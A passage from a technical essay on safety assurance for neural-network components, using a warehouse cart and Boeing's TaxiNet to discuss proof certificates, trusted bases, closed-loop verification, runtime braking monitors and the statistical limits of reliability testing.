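For each case, the certificate contains either a variable whose bounds conflict or a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the network's equations by these numbers, adds them up and compares the result with the bounds. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, but it never has to search.

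Producing certificates for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average and succeeded in almost all cases. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker was at first part of Marabou. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic, but its correctness proof was then unfinished. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that a checker with a complete proof existed by 2025. The design in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) also accepts a certificate only after a checker has confirmed it in exact fractions.

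TorchLean can import bounds from outside tools and recompute them in Lean. On 30 properties of digit networks, its own linear bounds proved six, while an outside solver produced bounds for 13. George and colleagues accept the outside results only after the Lean checker has replayed them. For this test, they ran the checker in ordinary 64-bit computer arithmetic. Lean's kernel can't check those operations, so the arithmetic is part of the trusted base.

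A certificate protects against a faulty verifier, but if the checker assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, the backdoors that Szász and colleagues describe remain possible. A team therefore needs both a certificate and an argument about rounding.

### Recording the rest as assumptions

TorchLean makes part of its trusted base explicit in its theorems. A theorem about the deployed program can include the assumption that the processor's 32-bit operations match the Lean model. Engineers can copy that assumption into an oval marked A in their GSN diagram, along with the settings under which it is supposed to hold.

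MLCert, the Coq system that bounds a classifier's error, has a different trusted base. Its axioms include two textbook results, Pinsker's and Gibbs' inequalities, and facts about floating-point numbers and the number of possible weight vectors. The trusted base also includes an unverified program that feeds the test images to the classifier.

| What the proof trusts | Assumption to record | Possible support |
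|---|---|---|
| TorchLean's GPU code | For the listed data shapes, number format and library version, each operation agrees with its Lean definition within a stated tolerance | Comparison tests on the cart's computer, repeated after every update |
| Processor arithmetic | Rounding and the treatment of very small numbers match the Lean model | Manufacturer's documentation, conformance tests |
| MLCert's two inequalities | The Coq statements match the textbook theorems | Expert review, or a Coq proof |
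| MLCert's counting axioms | The number of possible models in the bound is not too small | A Coq proof, or an independent calculation |
| MLCert's test program | It feeds in the right images and labels | Code review, a second implementation |

A false axiom can do more damage than faulty GPU code. Selsam and colleagues give the example of x/x = 1 without the condition that x isn't 0, from which one can prove 0 = 1 and then anything else. A faulty GPU operation only affects conclusions about programs that use it. Replacing the mathematical axioms with proofs should therefore come first, especially as it probably takes the least work of any item in the table. The GPU assumption needs more maintenance, since a driver update could make it false.

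### How much of the gap engineers can close

Engineering effort could close most of this gap. The compiled program has an exact meaning, and engineers can specify what it should compute without defining what a person is. CompCert shows that a compiler can be proved correct, and integer arithmetic makes sums independent of order if nothing overflows. The main obstacles are the size of GPU libraries, their frequent changes and the speed lost by fixing the order of operations. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, but a verifier can avoid that search by using a conservative error allowance. No proof can establish that a particular chip is undamaged and works as designed, and this limit applies equally to the cart's speed limiter.

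Closing the gap is not urgent for the cart's camera software. The evidence for claim 1a is a test, and if the team runs it on the cart's own computer with single frames, the result will reflect any errors from export, compilation and rounding. The gap matters more where a proof replaces testing, as with a small network that predicts whether a load of any permitted size will tip. Such a network has few units, so the team could verify it with a certificate and run it in integer arithmetic with little effort.

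## When the task has no formal definition

Certificates and integer arithmetic can make a proof apply to the program that runs on the warehouse cart, but the team still needs a property to prove. For the camera software, stating that property would require defining a person in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to do. Engineers can instead prove a property of the whole vehicle, such as that it stops before it hits anything.

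### Why nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

A one-megapixel colour photograph is a list of 3 million numbers from 0 to 255. A formal specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which lists show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to specify perception, notes that few of these lists make sense as pictures and that nobody can describe which ones. The claim "the software found every pedestrian" also depends on where the pedestrians really are. A formula that worked this out from the pixels without mistakes would be a perfect detector, and developers could use it instead of the network.

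*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and argues that any non-mathematical definition is ambiguous. This one arguably leaves out wheelchair users and someone kneeling to tie a shoe. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly specify such human categories and that examples are needed too. They also estimate that, without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, become unusable.

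Bensalem and colleagues point out that an error rate is easier to specify, and claim 1a in the cart's safety case is one. But someone has to look at each image to decide whether the software got it right, so a proof tool can't evaluate the claim on unlabelled images.

The white paper treats the data set as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set cannot adequately replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, while a training set covers only its own examples, which may not be representative. Local robustness extends each example only to a tiny region around it and concerns one image at a time. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that local robustness does not address what happens over many steps, when each steering action changes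 the next image.

Some useful requirements do not depend on a definition of a pedestrian. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad et al., 2022), the car's sensors detected her, but its perception software did not classify her consistently. The paper proposes a formal language for requirements on perception. The requirement "an object that stays in view keeps its class" is precise enough for a program to check on recorded drives. However, a detector that consistently misclassifies a person as a shelf would meet this requirement.

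### Specifying the vehicle instead of the network

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For object recognition, the property is missing. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) therefore suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole system, or of a part large enough to have a clear specification. One can then state the property without mentioning machine learning. In the paper's example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. For the cart, with speed v and distance d to the nearest object, one could require that d > 0 whenever v > 0.

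This also changes which mistakes matter. If the camera software misses a person 5 metres away in one frame and detects her in the next, the cart still stops in time. But a detector that is right in 99.9% of frames can still cause a collision if its misses occur in consecutive frames.

The proof now has to cover the whole system, from the camera to physical movement, and the environment it operates in. In rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues write, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allows for every conceivable behaviour would produce too many false alarms to be usable. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". This rule involves perceiving, deciding and acting. Engineers describe these in different terms, and it is hard to combine proofs about each into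 one about the vehicle.

### A proof with a bounded error

Open-loop verification determines what a network outputs for a given set of inputs. Closed-loop verification, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) defines it, checks whether a modelled vehicle moves safely when the network controls it. The camera is the difficult part to model.

One solution is to leave the camera out of the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a network's output as the true value of some quantity plus an error, so the proof needs only a bound on the error.

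Suppose the cart drives up to a loading dock and a network estimates its distance d from the wall. Ten times a second the network reports d + e, where e is its error. The controller sets the speed to 0.5 × (d + e − 0.5) metres per second, so that the cart should stop half a metre from the wall. If the cart changes speed instantly, its distance a tenth of a second later is

d′ = d − 0.05(d + e − 0.5) = 0.95d + 0.05(0.5 − e).

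Now assume that e is never more than 0.3 metres. If d is at least 0.2, then d′ is at least 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2. A cart that starts at least 0.2 metres from the wall therefore never gets closer than that. The proof still holds with the verified function `limit_speed`, because the function only makes the cart approach more slowly or stand still.

A single large error does little harm here. If the network overestimates the distance by 2 metres in one picture when the cart is half a metre away, the cart moves 10 centimetres. But if it overestimates by 0.6 metres in every picture, the cart hits the wall.

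If engineers simply choose the bound of 0.3 metres, it gives no formal guarantee. Conformal prediction derives a bound from data instead. The team measures the error on n labelled pictures, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the next picture comes from the same source, its error exceeds this bound with probability at most α. With 999 pictures and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error. At ten pictures a second, the error could still exceed that bound once every ten seconds on average. If the team uses the union bound to cover all 100 pictures of a ten-second approach with 99% confidence, it needs α = 0.01% and therefore at least 9,999 labelled pictures.

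Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculate the largest set of errors that a vehicle's controller can tolerate, prove the vehicle safe for every error in that set, and then compare the set with the perception network's actual errors. They tried this in simulation on a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. Under some conditions, over 90% of the network's outputs fell within the tolerated set, but under others the match was poor. They do not try to prove that a network stays within the set, because nobody fully knows how lighting or road surface affects the image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls such a set a "perception contract" and notes that earlier work checked it against the real network only with data.

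The method works better for estimating position than for recognizing objects. A team can measure the distance to a wall with a tape and compare it with the network's output without formally defining a wall. But if the software is supposed to report the distance to the nearest person and fails to detect that person, the error has no useful bound.

### TaxiNet, an aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. From pictures taken by a camera on the wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the line. A conventional controller uses both numbers to set the steering angle φ. In one version, with angles in degrees, the rule is

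φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead steers 1.48 degrees back towards it. At a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, it turns at about 1.5 degrees per second.

Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for violations of a system-level specification (*VERIFAI*, 2019). Each run started up to 8 metres off the line, and the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own. On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow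 interfered with the network, and the irregular results disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

They then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the network still had trouble at the intersection.

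All these results came from tests. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved a result for a version of the system with images of only 8 by 16 pixels. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) They replaced the camera with an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic runway pictures for a given p and θ. Two extra inputs account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the original network gives one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

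The proof divides all combinations of position and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause. Two equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft can reach after a short time Δt:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ,  θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the wheels. Repeating this step showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some cells near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out that it leaves the runway.

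The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore gives no assurance about the conditions that caused most trouble in Fremont and colleagues' tests. Katz and colleagues also checked how closely the generator could reproduce each training image, but this can't reveal what the training images lack.

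Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran a 24-layer TaxiNet network on 11,108 images and sorted its outputs into classes. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
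| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A program can combine these figures with a similar table for position and simple models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. When the calculation also allowed for the limited number of images, the researchers could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

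Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a source that never changes, and their model draws each new reading separately. Under these assumptions, the probability of five wrong readings in a row while the aircraft points right is 0.484⁵, or about 2.7%. But a shadow remains from one picture to the next, so if it causes the first wrong reading, it may well cause the next four too. The real probability could therefore be many times higher.

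### What remains unproved

By 2026, verifiers could handle more demanding tasks. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images from an existing generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

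No controller could have prevented most of these failures. At full braking the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In roughly 32% of the starting conditions, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. The network or controller might have caused the remaining failures, which make up only about 3% of the cells.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose extra inputs are physical conditions such as lighting, so a team can say which conditions a proof covers. They proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left the remaining 1,825 unresolved. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

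Each approach leaves a different claim for the assurance case to support:

| Study | Replacement for the camera | Claim that still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Set of tolerable errors | The network's errors stay in the set |
| Katz and colleagues | Image generator | It can produce every picture that the camera might take |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Table of error rates | The rates hold in use, and errors do not cluster |
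| Akinwande and colleagues | Generator with physical inputs | Its images match the camera's under the stated conditions |

For simple scenes, geometry can supply the missing connection between the physical scene and the camera image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on every pixel from the positions of the objects in view, but demonstrates this on standard control exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) addresses aircraft landing and describes the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to the camera image as a central challenge. A runway is a good candidate for such a model because it has a known shape and fixed markings, which people in a warehouse lack.

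### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance requires no proof about the network. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second. The high-performance controller may be a neural network, the high-assurance backup is simple enough to verify, and a runtime monitor selects between them.

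The monitor has to act early enough. Let R be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Engineers need to prove two statements:

- From every state in R, the backup keeps the system safe from then on.
- Whenever the monitor leaves the network in charge, the system will still be in R at the next check, whatever the network does.

If the system starts in R, it stays safe whatever the network does. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or training data.

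Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions. Like the filter on the learning gearbox, a shield blocks any action that could take the system out of R and lets the network choose another. The shield needs information about the current state, which is difficult to get for the systems in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025).

### A braking monitor for the cart

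Suppose the cart has a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the cart stops within

vt + v²/(2a).

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres. R contains every state in which the nearest object is at least that far away.

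The monitor checks the scanner every 0.1 seconds. The cart can travel up to 0.2 metres between checks, and the scanner can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The monitor should therefore brake at any reading of 1.9 metres or less. If the reading is higher, the object is more than 1.8 metres away, and at the next check it will still be more than 1.6 metres away. If the monitor brakes then, the cart stops in time. The proof relies on claim 1c, already proved for `limit_speed`, that the cart never exceeds 2 metres per second.

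Changing the assumptions changes the threshold considerably:

| Situation | Reading at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, 2 metres per second | 1.9 metres |
| Dry floor, 1 metre per second | 0.75 metres |
| Wet floor with half the deceleration, 2 metres per second | 2.9 metres |
| Dry floor, 2 metres per second, person walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second | 4.0 metres |

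In the last case, the cart needs up to 1.4 seconds to stop, including the wait for the next check, and the person covers 2.1 metres in that time. If someone mops the floor and the threshold stays at 1.9 metres, the cart can hit a stationary object at 1.4 metres per second. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the brakes would be false.

The monitor also partly solves the problem of someone stepping out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. The cart can't stop in time at 2 metres per second, but it can if it slows to 1 metre per second near shelves and the person stands still after stepping out.

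### What a monitor needs

A monitor can guarantee safety only if it has a safe fallback, accurate measurements that don't come from the network, and a correct physical model. Taxiing comes close to meeting these conditions. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a design from Collins Aerospace in which a monitor can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. The monitor estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, from conventional image processing that looks for the centreline, or from inertial sensors, and uses the source with the smallest expected error. Software generated the selection logic from a formal specification, together with a proof of correctness. To test the design, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

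The position estimates have their own weaknesses. Inertial sensors measure acceleration, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 1.5 metres, Boeing's whole tolerance, after about 17 seconds. Conventional image processing needs the same painted lines as the network, and those lines were obscured at the runway intersection in Fremont and colleagues' tests. Several monitors provide less protection when the same conditions can cause more than one of them to fail.

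Fallbacks are often harder to find than sensors. A taxiing aircraft can stop, though stopping on an active runway has risks. An aircraft in flight must keep flying, so its fallback must be a complete flight controller. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

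Recognition tasks lack an independent measurement to check the output against. Goodloe gives the example of a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a permitted area with exact boundaries. A monitor can check this during flight by comparing the aircraft's position with the boundary. Checking whether a classifier has correctly recognized a Persian cat would take a second classifier, which would need its own assurance case and might make the same mistakes.

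Some monitors use a network's internal activity to detect likely errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain patterns of this activity to large errors. When a picture triggers a rule, the system takes another picture, and after several failures in a row it stops. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The network's heading was correct for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed, so nearly a quarter of the accepted readings were still wrong. The researchers' model predicts that the aircraft is safer with this guard, but the rules came from known errors, and a new kind of picture could mislead the network without triggering any of them.

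The cart's scanner does not depend on the camera software, and it doesn't have to recognize people, because the monitor brakes for any object. So claim 1 no longer rests on claim 1a for people the scanner can detect in time. The camera software would still help the cart slow down earlier and more smoothly and detect people outside the scanner's view. The team would have to show that the scanner detects dark clothing and legs partly hidden by a pallet, that the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration with a full load, and how often the scanner or brakes fail, which only tests and operating records can reveal.

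The monitor also creates a practical problem, because a cart that stops for every object can't drive up to a pallet to collect it. If the developers let the monitor ignore pallets, the safety case again depends on a classifier, which has to tell pallets from people. The developers could avoid this by letting the cart approach objects only at marked loading bays, at a speed low enough that a collision would not injure anyone.

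## What testing and operating experience must supply

The proof about the cart's braking monitor doesn't establish how often the scanner misses someone or the brakes fail. The team has to estimate these rates from tests or from use, and the lower the rate it wants to claim, the more data it needs. No team can collect enough data to demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation requires of critical systems.

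### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs so many failure-free trials that a system with rate p would get through them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

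The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The 688 loads for the decision stump came from the same formula with a different confidence level.

Supporting claim 1a in the cart's safety case, that the software reports a person at least 99.9% of the time, takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. A single miss raises the 2,995 to about 4,740. The encounters have to be independent, so 3,000 frames of one person crossing an aisle count as roughly one trial. Different kinds of encounter also have to occur in the same proportions as in the warehouse.

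Demonstrating Claim 1, that the probability of an injury is below 10⁻³ a year, would take 3,000 cart-years without an injury, for example 1,000 carts for three years. Nobody can do that before launch, so the team has to build the claim from parts that it can test or prove separately.

### A billion hours without a failure

For civil airliners, the usual requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

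Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but usually not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years. Testing can be fast enough for systems that seldom act. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the single-copy test takes 1.3 years.

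A million simulators running in parallel could run 3 billion hours of tests in about four months, which is no longer an absurd length of time. But rare events would have to occur in the simulator as often as they do in reality, and events that its developers never thought of would not occur at all.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what failure-free operation implies about the future. If an observer has no prior opinion and a system has run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more and a 10% chance of 9,000 more. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours after a test of only 1,000 must believe in that figure almost completely before the test begins, for example because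 of a proof.

### Repairs and spare versions

Repairing each fault as it appears makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and only 1/70 after 130. Testing exposes the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure data from six programs to the reliability that aviation requires, and estimated that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

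A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini see no way to trust the repaired software except to run it for a long time. Retraining a neural network is a drastic repair because it can change every weight.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ an hour. But the failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly. Networks that learn from the same images probably share weaknesses for similar reasons.

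Testing whether software versions fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test them for 100 years, see no coincident failure, and wrongly conclude that they are independent.

### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one special case. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One consists of about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses such pairs. Channel A is complex and is expected to fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning its design contains no fault that could cause a critical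 failure.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

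The multiplication is valid because B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. A demand on which A fails may be unusually hard, but this does not change the probability that B has a fault. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one failure in 10 million demands.

If two channels are merely reliable, their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and the channels fail only on those. Channel A fails on 1% of the hard demands and channel B on 10%, so their overall failure rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even if they fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 1 demand in 100,000, which is 100 times the product of their overall rates.

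The figure of one in 10 million is an average that reflects the assessors' uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99.9% chance that it is, in which case no design fault will make the pair fail. Otherwise the pair may fail as often as A alone, once in 10,000 demands.

Several conditions apply:

- **Channel A:** The rule of three calls for 30,000 failure-free demands, chosen with the same probabilities as in operation, and a reliable way to judge each response. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴.
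- **Channel B:** If a test or an analysis reveals any fault, the claim of perfection is lost and the team must replace the whole channel.
- **Common causes:** Both channels may share a component or a mistaken idea of what safety requires. If C is the probability of such a flaw, the bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B.

Common causes can easily dominate the bound. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a conservative value for C, based on British nuclear practice. The bound is then about one failure in 100,000 demands, and 99% of it comes from C. Even with C = 10⁻⁷, a value they find plausible, the bound is one in 5 million, twice what it would be if C were zero.

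### What a proof contributes to the second number

Formal verification supports the estimate of p_B because a proof, like the claim of perfection, covers all demands. But a program proved correct may still be imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. The specification may omit something that safety requires, the proof may cover only the design and not the executable code, or the trusted base may contain a mistake. Assessors could allow a probability of 1 in 2,000 for a wrong specification, 1 in 4,000 for the compiler and proof tools, and 1 in 4,000 for false physical assumptions, giving a total of 1 in 1,000 for p_B.

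These figures would be expert judgments. Supporting 1 in 1,000 with a track record would take about 3,000 similar verified programs, none of which turned out to have a critical fault. Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection to trusting a development method on the grounds that it has always worked. After n successes in n projects, someone who started with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten. They expected proofs to give "practically complete" assurance one day for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Proofs that took less work could help by extending verification to the executable code and perhaps by making a track record of thousands of programs possible.

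In a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

In the cart, the camera software could be channel A and the laser scanner with its braking monitor channel B. With 1,000 encounters a year, p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.001, the bound is 10⁻³ failures a year, the limit in claim 1. But both channels use the same brakes. If C is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the expected number of failures rises to about 0.011 a year, 11 times the limit. Further work on the monitor's proof would then barely reduce this number, so the team should improve the brakes.

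The scanner has to be perfect too. If testers find one dark jacket that it can't detect, B is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than for the camera alone. For the same reason, a camera network with known test errors can't be channel B. A small network might qualify if engineers could prove its critical properties for every input in its operating domain.

### Weighting robustness results by use

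Channel A still needs a failure rate, and local robustness results do not provide one, because they ignore how often the inputs occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to fill this gap. They estimate the probability λ that a classifier gets the next input in operation wrong:

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

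The sum runs over small regions of the input space, called cells. Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model misclassifies. If 90% of inputs fall in a cell with an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% fall in a cell with a rate of 5%, the overall error rate λ is 0.59%.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that each should have only one correct label.
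2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing data collected from use.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell, usually by running the model on random inputs from it.
4. Combine the results and calculate an upper confidence limit.

Images have far too many cells for this. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate frequencies for the compressed data, and check only a sample of regions. Their results depend heavily on these choices. "Hardened" networks are those trained on images that an attack had altered.

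| Data | Error on test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits, ordinary network | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| MNIST digits, hardened network | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, ordinary network | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, hardened network | 16.3% | 9.7% |

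λ is the error rate on random inputs from use, so the two columns should roughly agree if the test data represented use. For the first data set, even the 97.5% upper limit on λ is 0.49%, about a quarter of the measured test error. A likely reason is that a cell containing no data gets the label that the model itself predicts most often there, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. This would also explain why the gap is tenfold with sparse data and much smaller with dense data. For the digits, Dong and colleagues note that the weights are very uneven, so a few regions have a large influence. For CIFAR10, the regions include photographs in which every value may change by 10% of the brightness range, which an ordinary camera would rarely produce.

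The method makes seven assumptions. Three concern labels: inputs with different labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, which can be determined from the data; every cell has a single correct label; and the model does better than random guessing in every cell. Two concern use: the data are representative of the inputs met in use, and all inputs within a cell are equally likely. The last two are that estimates for different cells are independent and that, for images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling regions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually balance their training data, which makes the data unrepresentative of use, and that independence is hard to justify. The confidence limit does not account for the possibility that any of these assumptions is false.

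Formal verification could establish an error rate of λ_i = 0 for a cell, but only if the proof covers the whole cell. If a verifier proves the network correct in a region with 99% of the cell's radius, that region fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cell's volume for a small photograph with 3,072 values. A cautious team would have to count the rest as errors. In four example regions, the verifier AI2 failed to prove the network correct in any, although sampling put the error rate below 10⁻¹⁸ in three of them.

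In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspected pipes and tanks. Dong and colleagues used a fault tree to trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to an object. They wanted to base the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers but lacked data on it. In a second study, a wheeled robot recognized five kinds of traffic sign. Hardening its network reduced the mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and according to the reliability estimates, this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

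The most convincing check used CORONET, a decision tree with only 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method gave about the same answer as 100,000 random samples.

### Waymo's record

A company with a large fleet can count failures instead of modelling them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had over 1,000, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

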